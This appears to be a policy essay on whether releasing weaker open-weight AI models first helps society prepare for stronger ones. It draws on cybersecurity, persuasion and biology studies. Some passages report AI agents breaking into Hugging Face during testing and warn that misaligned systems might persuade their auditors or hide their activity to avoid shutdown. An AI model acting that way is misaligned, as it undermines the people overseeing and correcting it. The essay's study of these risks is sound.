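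Z.ai went public in January 2026. Its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion by mid-July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, according to CAISI. Investors clearly expected rapid growth, so Z.ai had good reason to publicise a model that rivalled the best American ones, and a warning that the model was almost too capable to release was good publicity. Irregular makes its money studying AI security, so it also benefits when people worry about the subject. CAISI and AISI don't sell models, though CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China over AI.

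These interests do not cast doubt on the main findings, because Z.ai, Anthropic, CAISI and Irregular wanted different things from the debate and still all found that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking for an open model. They disagreed about whether publishing the model was wise.

### How defenders used open models

The clearest defensive use of an open model came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face tried to use leading American models in its investigation, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports.

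This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Z.ai's. The American models refused because of their developers' rules, and a scheme that approved security teams in advance could have solved the problem without publishing any weights. OpenAI had already made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive in June. Hugging Face also managed with GLM-5.2, which is weaker than GLM-5.3, so the case does not show that defenders needed the stronger model.

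Security companies found GLM-5.2 useful too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in tests by Graphistry and Semgrep, it performed about as well as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. Graphistry called it the first open-weight model it would recommend for this kind of security work. Graphistry also suggested that Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 without permission. Z.ai did not respond to Axios about this. If Graphistry was right, restricting access to closed models might also slow their open rivals.

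Z.ai reported the largest number of discoveries by open models. When it announced GLM-5.3, it published a register of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its GLM models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. At the time, Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of them and was keeping the rest secret, according to news.baeke.info (2026), a small news site. Such secrecy is normal while maintainers prepare fixes. The disclosed flaws had not necessarily been fixed, and some of the secret ones may already have had fixes.

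Even so, Z.ai's plan left too little time for repairs. About 98 per cent of the flaws were still secret two weeks before Z.ai was due to publish the model. After the release, anyone could point GLM-5.3 at the same projects and might find the same flaws. Two weeks was probably enough to test the model's safeguards, but not for volunteers on 269 projects to repair thousands of bugs. Z.ai could have set the release date according to how many of the serious flaws had fixes.

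Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. This is useful to maintainers who may have no security staff, but a company can do it through a hosted model without publishing any weights.

### Attacks

It is much harder to tell how much open models have helped attackers. The victim of a break-in can often see what the intruder did, but not which model, if any, suggested it. In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that "open-source AI agents" had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is the software that lets a model use tools and act on the results. An open-source agent can run on a hosted model, so the attackers may not have used open weights. The report also came out before GLM-5.3's weights were released.

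The best-documented cases involve hosted models. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 describes people who misused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). But nobody can monitor downloaded models the way a company can monitor models it hosts, so the records would look much the same whether criminals used open models rarely or all the time.

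In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that this difference in visibility changes how attackers behave. On a hosted service, they risk revealing their methods, targets and goals to the developer. He believes fear of this exposure had limited their use of advanced AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 removed that fear. GLM-5.2 was the first open model widely considered capable of long, independent work. On this view, an open model can be more dangerous than a stronger closed one.

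Saxe's argument is plausible, particularly for spies, who have the most to lose from exposure. But the risk didn't deter the people in Anthropic's report from using Claude, and nobody has a good count of the attackers who stayed away.

Anthropic's report also gives some reason to doubt that vulnerability counts are a good measure of safety. It argues that AI affects attacks as a whole more than it affects exploit-building alone, because it lets attackers work faster and reach more targets with fewer people. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password does not need a software flaw. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI recommended regular updates, strict access controls and detailed activity logs, which organisations can put in place without access to an advanced model.

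### Who was left out

The months of restricted access directly helped only some defenders. AISI describes the open-weight lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the most capable closed systems. Everyone else had to wait for those defenders to find flaws in software that everyone else also used, and then for repairs. A regional hospital could benefit if a Glasswing participant found a flaw in the operating system the hospital ran, but the hospital could not use Mythos Preview to examine its own old booking software.

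Access also depended on nationality. In June, the US government restricted Anthropic's newer models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. This open model may then have been the best one a security team in Brazil or Indonesia could rely on. Giving such teams access to tools is a stronger argument for openness than building general familiarity with AI, because a team that understands the threat may still lack the tools.

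Anthropic or a government could have reduced the problem by admitting more foreign companies and public bodies to the restricted release, or by scanning their code for them. But a Chinese bank would have had little reason to expect an invitation from an American company.

### Whether the head start made people safer

In the timing model, the demonstration and the warning came at the same time, in April. An open model with similar exploit-building ability followed less than five months later, near the lower end of AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months. How long defenders needed is harder to establish because it depends on when users installed the fixes. Researchers would need to know when defenders found each serious flaw, when maintainers fixed it, when most users installed the fix, and when any attack exploited the flaw.

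Even those dates wouldn't show how much damage an open release would have caused, because nobody published the weights of a model like Mythos Preview in April. Open release would probably have been worse than restricted release, since attackers would have started looking for flaws at the same time as defenders, and the 10,000 discoveries suggest there were many to find. But attackers need time to learn a new tool and choose targets, and some defenders whom Anthropic left out would have started months sooner.

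A low number of attacks by the end of 2026 would not settle the question either. Defenders may have fixed the right flaws, or attackers may have found it easier to keep stealing passwords. Attackers may also have broken into systems without anyone noticing yet. By early December, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only a little over three months.

The case fits OpenAI's advice on dangerous open models better than the five-link claim, because warning and limited access came before publication. Governments and companies learned what this kind of AI could do from Anthropic's announcement and AISI's tests, when no open model could do it. GLM-5.2 gave defenders an open model two months before GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face used it well. But GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, so people who judged open models by it would have underestimated the next one.

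## Whether defences built for weaker models work against stronger ones

A security team that practised on GLM-5.2 in July could download a model in September that was more than twice as good at building exploits. Probably some of the team's lessons still applied and others were out of date. Step-by-step release prepares society only if enough of these lessons still apply to later models. This fifth link in the argument depends on transfer, the degree to which a defence built against one model or threat works against a later, different one.

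How well a defence transfers should depend mostly on what it relies on.

| Defence | What it relies on | What a stronger model may change |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting traces, such as with an image classifier | Patterns in a generator's output | The patterns fade or take a new form |
| Preparing people, such as with training or warning labels | People noticing a trick and resisting it | The trick becomes more convincing |
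| Protecting the asset, such as with call-back checks or offline backups | A step that the attacker has to complete | Little, unless the model finds a way around the step |

Defences that look for traces of AI generation should be the least reliable, because developers remove those traces as they improve their products. An image generator that draws teeth more accurately leaves a detector fewer errors to find, even if nobody meant to evade it. Human weaknesses change much more slowly, so teaching people to recognise false urgency may stay useful for decades, although a better model can exploit the same weakness more skilfully. A call-back check before a transfer works however good the cloned voice is, because the thief still needs the money to leave the account.

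The earlier evidence mostly fits this order. Many detectors performed close to chance on fakes from 2024, and one skilled copy-editor could no longer spot machine-written text after a single model release. Supervised exams, by contrast, work however well a chatbot writes. In 2017, the NotPetya attack wiped nearly all the servers that controlled log-ins at the shipping firm Maersk. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it, and Maersk used its data to rebuild the network. An offline copy would have been just as useful against more sophisticated malware.

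Trace detection can still transfer to new models when it draws on varied examples. Four of the five expert readers coped well with a new kind of model, and classifiers trained on thousands of generators did fairly well on unfamiliar ones. Asset protection can be incomplete, since a backup restores files that an attacker has destroyed but can't make stolen files secret again.

Defenders can also slow an attacker down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the examples of requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting the speed of transfers and locking accounts. In its mathematical model, a small change in the relative speed of defenders and attackers matters as much as an exponential change in the number of attacks.

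Open weights help most with building detectors, which are likely to transfer worst to stronger models. This somewhat weakens the case for open release. Call-back checks and offline backups should transfer better, but a company can introduce them without having run a voice cloner. Contact with the technology may persuade a manager to adopt these measures, though a news story might do the same.

### AI against expert persuaders

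Many defences depend on people to carry them out. A payroll clerk may know that she should call back to verify a request and still let a persuasive caller talk her out of it. Companies have long dealt with human con artists, but that experience may not be enough if AI is much more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of people in four experiments, analysing 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal with a human or an AI, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

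One group of human persuaders was selected through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

Compared with the control conversation, ordinary recruits moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional fundraisers by 6.9, the tournament's best performers by 7.2, the debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

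When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations. That is reassuring about a single political conversation but not about fraud, because a fraudster only needs the clerk to stay persuaded until she has sent the money.

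Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether contact with the AI helped the debaters it had beaten. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them talk to the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect on opinion rose by only 1 point (margin of error −0.5 to 2.5). The coaching trained people to persuade rather than to resist persuasion, so it is only indirect evidence about the public. But it suggests that studying a stronger system may not be enough to keep up with it.

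Limiting the AI's length and speed worked better than coaching the debaters. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI was held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims tended to be more persuasive. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants hardly noticed the difference.

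A messaging service could impose a similar limit without knowing which model, if any, was writing. The limit should carry over to later models better than a detector would, provided those models still persuade by volume. But a persuader under the limit would still be as effective as a coached champion, and the limit would have no effect on a website that the persuader controls.

### Whether it helps to know that the speaker is an AI

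Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so their experiments cannot show whether knowing this would have made anyone harder to persuade. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, people found arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. In another, the label made little difference when the message suited the reader's personality.

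People may criticise an argument and still change their minds, so it is better to measure their opinions before and after they read it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Everyone read a message that GPT-4o had written about a policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing. Support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the labels.

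Two years later, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a much newer model in live conversation with 1,500 British adults. Opinion moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one, even though at least 98 per cent of participants in every group knew that they had been talking to a chatbot. Those who saw no label had evidently learned what a chatbot sounds like.

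A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its purpose. Opinion in this group moved by only 6.3 points. The label alone had made no measurable difference, but learning the chatbot's aim halved its influence.

This kind of warning may work fairly well against stronger models too, because it doesn't depend on flaws in the chatbot's writing. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested only one model, and they caution that people may become used to the warning. It also depends on the operator being honest. A regulator can require a company to include the warning, but someone running a downloaded model for a covert campaign has a strong incentive to leave it out.

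Warnings did less in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which one book in five was secretly sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22 per cent chose one, compared with 61 per cent of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Among chatbot users who were warned in advance and saw the sponsored books labelled, the figure was 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The familiar word "sponsored" may alarm people less than reading that a chatbot has orders to deceive them.

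Salvi and colleagues used five models, including the open-weight DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3, and found no significant differences between them. For this sort of persuasion, the open models already seemed about as effective as the closed ones.

### What a null result in biology means

The largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices shows why supporters of release should be careful about assuming that the next release is safe because a weaker model appears to do no harm.

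Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models of summer 2025, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used is not known to cause disease.

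The main test was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

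Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of people to succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it, far more than actually did. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures suggested a possible modest benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 per cent against 55) and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis that they added afterwards, combining all the tasks, estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

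Even a precise null result would say little about the next model, because success on a long task can rise abruptly. Suppose a project has three stages and a novice has a 40 per cent chance of getting through each. She finishes with probability

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 6 per cent

If a better model raises each chance to 60 per cent, the figure becomes

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22 per cent

When the novice's chance of completing each stage rises by half, her chance of finishing the whole project more than triples. A trial that counted only finished projects would show very little until shortly before the danger became serious.

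A failed attack also gives defenders little practice. If novices cannot make a virus, hospitals see no unusual patients and public health agencies have no outbreak to trace. They can run exercises, but those don't require releasing a model. A null result may even weaken defences if a government postpones spending because of it.

People can also learn lessons that soon go out of date. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. The AI group may well have been right about the models they used. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But a conclusion that AI is little use in a laboratory would have been based on the models of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

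### Screening DNA orders

Most people who want a particular piece of DNA order it from a company. Many suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Toner includes this screening among the measures governments could strengthen before capable models spread. Many biological attacks would require the attacker to obtain DNA, so screening applies whether the attacker's advice came from a textbook, a hosted chatbot or an open model.

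Screening rules were weak at the start of 2026. In the United States, a 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they had not published a new version by the end of the year. British guidance was voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, but the European Parliament and member states still had to agree on a law. Many large suppliers already screened through an industry group, but a customer could look for a supplier that did not.

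Screening also carries over to stronger models less well than a call-back check, because it depends on recognising what is dangerous. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that some screening software missed them. The team worked only on computers and did not make the toxins. It had privately warned the software's makers, whose updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the rewritten versions most likely to work.

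The supplier was still the right place for the checkpoint, but the software needed an update when design tools improved. This is good evidence that testing defences against new AI tools helps. The defenders tested in private and fixed most of the weakness before the public heard about it.

### What happens when both sides get better tools

A stronger model may help defenders as much as attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) partly address who gains when both improve. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, they argue that growing investment on both sides often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

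Their model of software flaws shows why. Suppose a program contains N flaws. Attackers put in enough effort to find A of them and defenders enough to find D, and each side searches at random. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

For a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives:

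| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws left to attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching by both sides at first gives attackers more flaws to use. Eventually defenders find nearly all the flaws, leaving attackers almost none. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line but a large enough one can cover the whole front.

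The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that defenders fix every flaw they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the result depends on companies investing in defence, and many do not. If each side finds eight of ten flaws but defenders have fixed only three, attackers have on average 8 × 7/10 = 5.6 to use instead of 1.6. Nobody knows how many flaws remain after Project Glasswing, so nobody can say whether software has passed the point where better tools favour defence.

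One part of the analysis supports openness. Defenders do better when they and attackers tend to find the same flaws, because there are then fewer flaws that only attackers know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe think highly optimised tools might increase this overlap. If both sides ran the same open model, their discoveries might overlap a good deal, which would help defenders who ran it first and fixed what they found.

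Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together are enough for defence to win in the long run, though it might win without them. Two of the conditions are that defenders can block any single route of attack by covering it fully, and that they can eventually cover all the routes. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship under missile attack could cover every route. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of success, on average 5 of 10 missiles get through, or 50 of 100. Greater investment on both sides leads to more hits, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before there were enough to cover every route.

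They left phishing and pathogens for later work. Probably no one could defend against every persuasive argument, so persuasion may be closer to the missile case than to software. Biology looks worse, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the spread of models in a field like biotechnology may be an unacceptable risk even while the leading developers stay ahead. A country's experience of patching software faster would be a poor guide to how well it would cope with a new disease.

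### Systems that act on their own

In all these cases, a person is using AI for some purpose. Toner doubts that experience with misuse would help much with losing control of AI. Bernardi and colleagues are more willing to apply one framework to both problems. One of their three main examples is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, and they note that some such cases involve no user.

Toner's doubt is reasonable for defences that assume a human opponent. The threat of prison deters some criminals, and the fear of exposure may deter some spies. An AI system that pursues a goal nobody intended may not respond to either. Investigators can often follow stolen money to a thief, but such a system might not seek money.

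Asset protection depends less on who the attacker is. When the AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, they had to get past ordinary security. Strict access controls can stop AI agents as well as human intruders, and a spare power station is useful whatever disabled the main one. Preparing for human hackers should therefore help against AI agents that attack from outside.

Defences built for weaker models may help much less against an agent that a company has given access to its systems than against an outside attacker. An agent that is allowed to approve payments, manage the backups and read the security logs doesn't have to defeat any of those protections. Human approval is also a weaker safeguard if the agent can influence the person giving it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with the wrong objectives might use persuasion on the people who audit them.

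Lessons from weaker agents may also be misleading. The agents METR assessed in early 2026 could not make themselves very hard to stop. Staff who practise shutting down agents like these learn something useful about monitoring and access, but not how to stop an agent that hides its activity well, and a series of easy successes may make them overconfident. A company can rely less on these lessons by keeping some backups and shutdown controls where no agent can reach them.

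## When more capable models turn the argument around

While society practises on a weaker model, some people misuse it. The practice is worth that harm only if its lessons help against misuse of the next model. As models get stronger, misuse does more damage and the lessons may carry over less well, so at some point the same reasoning could count against early release.

### A condition for release

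If adaptation is the only benefit, releasing a model pays when

t × g × H > h

- h is the harm people do because of this release.
- H is the harm to expect at the next level of capability if nobody learns anything from this one.
- g is the share of H that the lessons could prevent if they applied fully to the next level.
- t is transfer, from 0 if none of the lessons carry over to 1 if they all do.

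The table works through two cases with invented numbers and an arbitrary unit of harm.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from this release (h) | 10 | 100 |
| Harm expected at the next level (H) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share that learning could prevent (g) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Transfer (t) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harm prevented later (t × g × H) | 24 | 60 |
| Net result of release | +14 | −40 |

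The answer changes in the second case because transfer falls, not because all the harms are ten times greater. Release breaks even when t = h ÷ (g × H), which is one third in both cases. If transfer had stayed at 0.8, releasing the stronger model would have prevented 240 units of harm and caused 100. Higher stakes alone are therefore a poor argument against release, because they also make preparation more valuable. The answer changes if the lessons stop carrying over, if there is less to learn, or if the current model's harm grows faster than the next one's.

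Transfer and learning also pull against each other, because open weights add most to g through detectors, the defences that seem to transfer worst.

The test is harder to pass if the developer could host the weaker model instead of publishing its weights. Suppose hosting would teach people enough to prevent 20 per cent of the later harm, compared with 30 per cent for publishing, and would cause only 1 unit of harm. Publishing the weights would then prevent a further 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8 units of harm but cause 9 more, so it wouldn't be worth it even in the favourable case.

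The condition leaves out ordinary benefits, such as cheaper software and better research. If these were worth more than 40 units, releasing the stronger model would still be right, but because of those benefits rather than because it helps society adapt.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A small chance of disaster can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If the weaker model also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 20,000 units of harm, h rises from 10 to 30, which is more than the 24 units that release prevents. The next model may have a greater chance of causing disaster, which would raise H too, but that strengthens the case for release only if practice with the current model teaches people how to prevent that kind of disaster.

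The developer also has to estimate h for as long as copies exist. *Thoughts on open source AI*, an online essay whose author endorsed it only about 50 per cent, gives the example of an open model that is harmless until somebody combines it with a stronger model released a few months later. An evaluation on the release date could miss that risk completely.

Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This makes waiting valuable when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Suppose a developer thinks the two cases in the table are equally likely. Releasing now has an expected result of (14 − 40) ÷ 2 = −13. If the developer can first find out which case applies, it will release only in the good one, for an expected result of 14 ÷ 2 = +7. Waiting leaves people less time to practise, but in this example the harm from the delay would have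 to exceed 20 for immediate release to be better.

### When a rival releases an equal model

If a rival has already published an equally good model, a second release adds much less harm, but people also learn less from it. A developer may argue that this makes holding back pointless. But if 95 per cent of the harm and learning would happen anyway, releasing the stronger model still causes 5 units of harm and prevents 3, so it remains a mistake, though a much smaller one. Releasing the weaker model is still worthwhile, but the gain falls from 14 units to 0.7.

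The second release might do better than this if it came with stronger safeguards or better documentation, and worse if it was cheaper to run.

Developers judge similar models differently. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated open model R1 then scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but Anthropic's caution could not have stopped another developer from openly releasing an equally capable model.

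The argument is weaker when the rival has not released anything yet. Two companies could each justify releasing a model by predicting that the other was about to release one, and their releases would make both predictions true.

### Small risks that add up

Sayash Kapoor and co-authors developed marginal-risk analysis for open models, which measures how much risk a model adds to what already exists. It is a useful check on exaggerated fears, since a model that repeats what anyone can find online adds little danger. But every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten successive releases could each raise the risk by 10 per cent, without any one looking alarming, and together bring it to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰).

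Tse and colleagues credit this objection to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and advise developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. Most evaluations do not systematically compare models with a baseline, so it is difficult to check whether risk has accumulated this way.

There is better evidence that a problem could spread widely. According to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, people have published 151,448 models derived from Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Many of these could share a flaw in the original, and a corrected version helps only if their developers adopt it. The figure doesn't measure how many derived models have caused harm.

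Supporters of release can reply that the risks from different models often overlap, so a phisher who already has nine good writing models gains little from a tenth. Defences also accumulate, because a company that adopts call-back checks after one release still has them for the next. These replies are fairly strong when successive models are similar, but weak when each new model can do something the last one could not.

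The simplest remedy is to compare each model with two baselines, last month's tools and those available on a fixed earlier date. Tse and colleagues suggest lighter checks for open models well below the closed frontier, but this baseline also moves as closed models improve. A model that is far behind the leaders in 2028 might still help a novice make a virus. A closed model with the same ability is also a poor baseline if only a few approved defenders can use it.

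### Readiness or complacency

Releasing weaker models first may make people complacent. Someone who has heard that ten models were dangerous, and has seen nothing bad happen, may ignore the warning about the eleventh. That would make g negative, because experience with weak models would increase the harm from strong ones.

The evidence for this is indirect. OpenAI cited the lack of significant misuse of GPT-2 when it argued for weight releases, and participants in the 2025 biology trial became less convinced that AI was helping them. Neither shows that anyone took fewer precautions against later models. *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the lack of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety.

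Visible harm seems to have the opposite effect, as when the Grok affair led to a European ban. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks politics usually works this way. He argues that after 9/11, COVID and the Hugging Face break-in, people who had resisted preparing for a threat reacted strongly to it, perhaps too strongly. He expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective. The first sign might be an anthrax letter campaign that kills two people instead of one. He thinks governments would then ban open models long before anyone could wipe out a town.

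Alexander acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack as a warning. Suppose serious attempts occur once every two years on average, and AI's contribution doubles every four months. It would grow from twofold to a thousandfold in about nine doublings, or three years. If attempts occur at random, the chance of none in that time is e^(−1.5), or about 22 per cent. Alexander thinks AI would make attempts more frequent, which would lower this figure, and he expects hacking to get the government's attention first.

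A ban after the first attack could stop new releases, but anyone who had already downloaded the model used in the attack would still have it. Alexander doesn't address this weakness. If a government relies on early warning, the warning has to come from a model too weak to do much more damage.

### Rules that tie openness to readiness

Several proposals would make a release depend on how well society could cope with it. The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 looks at four things:

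- where and how people will use the model
- who might cause harm with it
- what the model can do after skilled people have retrained it
- how well society can withstand and recover from the harm

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. An acceptable model gets a full open release, one with tolerable risks gets a restricted or staged release, and one with unacceptable risks stays private for now.

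Tse and colleagues set a lower danger threshold for open models than for hosted ones, because a developer that releases its weights can't block users the way a hosting company can. They recognise that open release can strengthen society by giving defenders better tools, provided that defenders improve faster than attackers. That proviso is close to the condition for release given above.

Under the framework, developers make one overall judgement rather than testing each factor separately, which gives them considerable freedom. The framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, although the public got the weights within weeks of the announcement. It also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk.

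A developer can sometimes make a model safer instead of waiting for society to become stronger. Tse and colleagues report that removing dangerous material from the training data is among the most durable defences available. Models trained this way resist harmful retraining much better than models that receive safety training afterwards, and they do as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it.

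*Beyond the Binary* argues that developers should have to provide credible evidence that the risks are manageable before opening a model. It suggests following the example of medical databases such as UK Biobank, which lets approved researchers use sensitive data under security rules. Outside researchers could similarly work with a model in a closed environment without getting the weights. The paper also accepts that some models may become too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

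*Thoughts on open source AI* proposes the strictest sequence. Someone would first test what new harms the model made possible, including after retraining and in combination with the best closed models. They would then tell the people who could prevent those harms, and the developer could release the weights only once society was robust to them. If the model could design a new pathogen, for example, DNA suppliers might first have to screen every order. If it had discovered how to make a black hole out of rocks and air, with no defence against it, the developer could never release the weights.

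The idea comes from responsible disclosure in cryptography. When Google found a way to break SHA-1, a widely used security function, it waited 90 days before publishing the details. The AI proposal has no such deadline. This protects people if repairs take ten years, but it also removes the pressure to make them. The author suggests fining companies that are too slow to make repairs.

Commenters objected that testers could never rule out every new harm, because the number of possible harms is enormous. They also said that small developers could not afford the tests and that nobody would have much reason to certify that society was ready. The author replied that the rule should cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That would exempt most small projects but would not shorten the list of possible harms. The author also thought that dangerous models might arrive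 long before the defences, in which case the proposal would amount to a ban on open models "with extra steps".

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes that AI companies given legal protection for cooperating on security should have to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after an independent risk evaluation. The main aim is to compete with China, whose models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026. A regular schedule would help defenders plan, but an evaluation of the model alone would not show whether hospitals and water companies were ready for it.

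### How anyone could measure readiness

A rule that depends on resilience needs a way to measure it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from disaster planning. It divides the problem into vulnerability (conditions that expose a country to harm), coping capacity (the ability to respond and recover right after a shock), and adaptive capacity (policies that reduce the danger over the longer term).

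| | Cyberattack | Chemical or biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services | Population density and health |
| Coping capacity | Share of systems with the latest security fixes | Stockpiles of medicines and protective supplies |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future security staff | Screening of DNA orders |

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data and found several things the country could improve, including its medical stockpiles and government agencies' security practices. But they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody had defined "enough" and they had no comparable scores for other countries. Many of their sources were international rankings, and they found no cybersecurity index that published usable detail.

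Country rankings are a poor basis for release decisions because they stay the same if every country falls behind attackers at the same rate. High ranks can also mislead. The Global Health Security Index, which Gandhi and colleagues used for biological risks, ranked the United States first and Britain second in 2019, shortly before COVID killed large numbers of people in both.

It would be more useful to measure how quickly and reliably defenses work. A government could record how long hospitals take to install an urgent security fix, then compare that with how long it takes before an open model can exploit the flaw. It could also run drills, such as sending test orders to DNA suppliers to see which ones they stop. These measures cover only threats someone has thought of, but they give a developer a date or a failure rate instead of a rank.

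The framework also assesses preparedness one country at a time, while anyone can download an open model anywhere. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers adjust safeguards to how prepared each country is. A company that hosts its model can do this, but a developer releasing open weights would have to consider the least prepared countries the model might be used against. Under a strict rule, those countries' lack of preparedness could delay the release for everyone.

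### The positions in 2026

The dispute became public on 24 July 2026, when technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter supporting open weights. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI soon joined Nvidia, Meta and the other signatories, although both offer mostly closed models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories by early August. The letter sets no limit on the size of released models, but its signatories included EleutherAI, which in 2021 had ruled out releasing a model of truly unprecedented size.

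Most of the letter is about competition, lower costs and customers' control over their own data. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can recall them and modified versions are hard to trace. It responds that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers', and that many independent teams will find flaws a single company would miss. This argument concerns defence at the current level of capability. The letter does not claim that experience with one model prepares people for the next, so poor transfer of that experience would not refute its argument.

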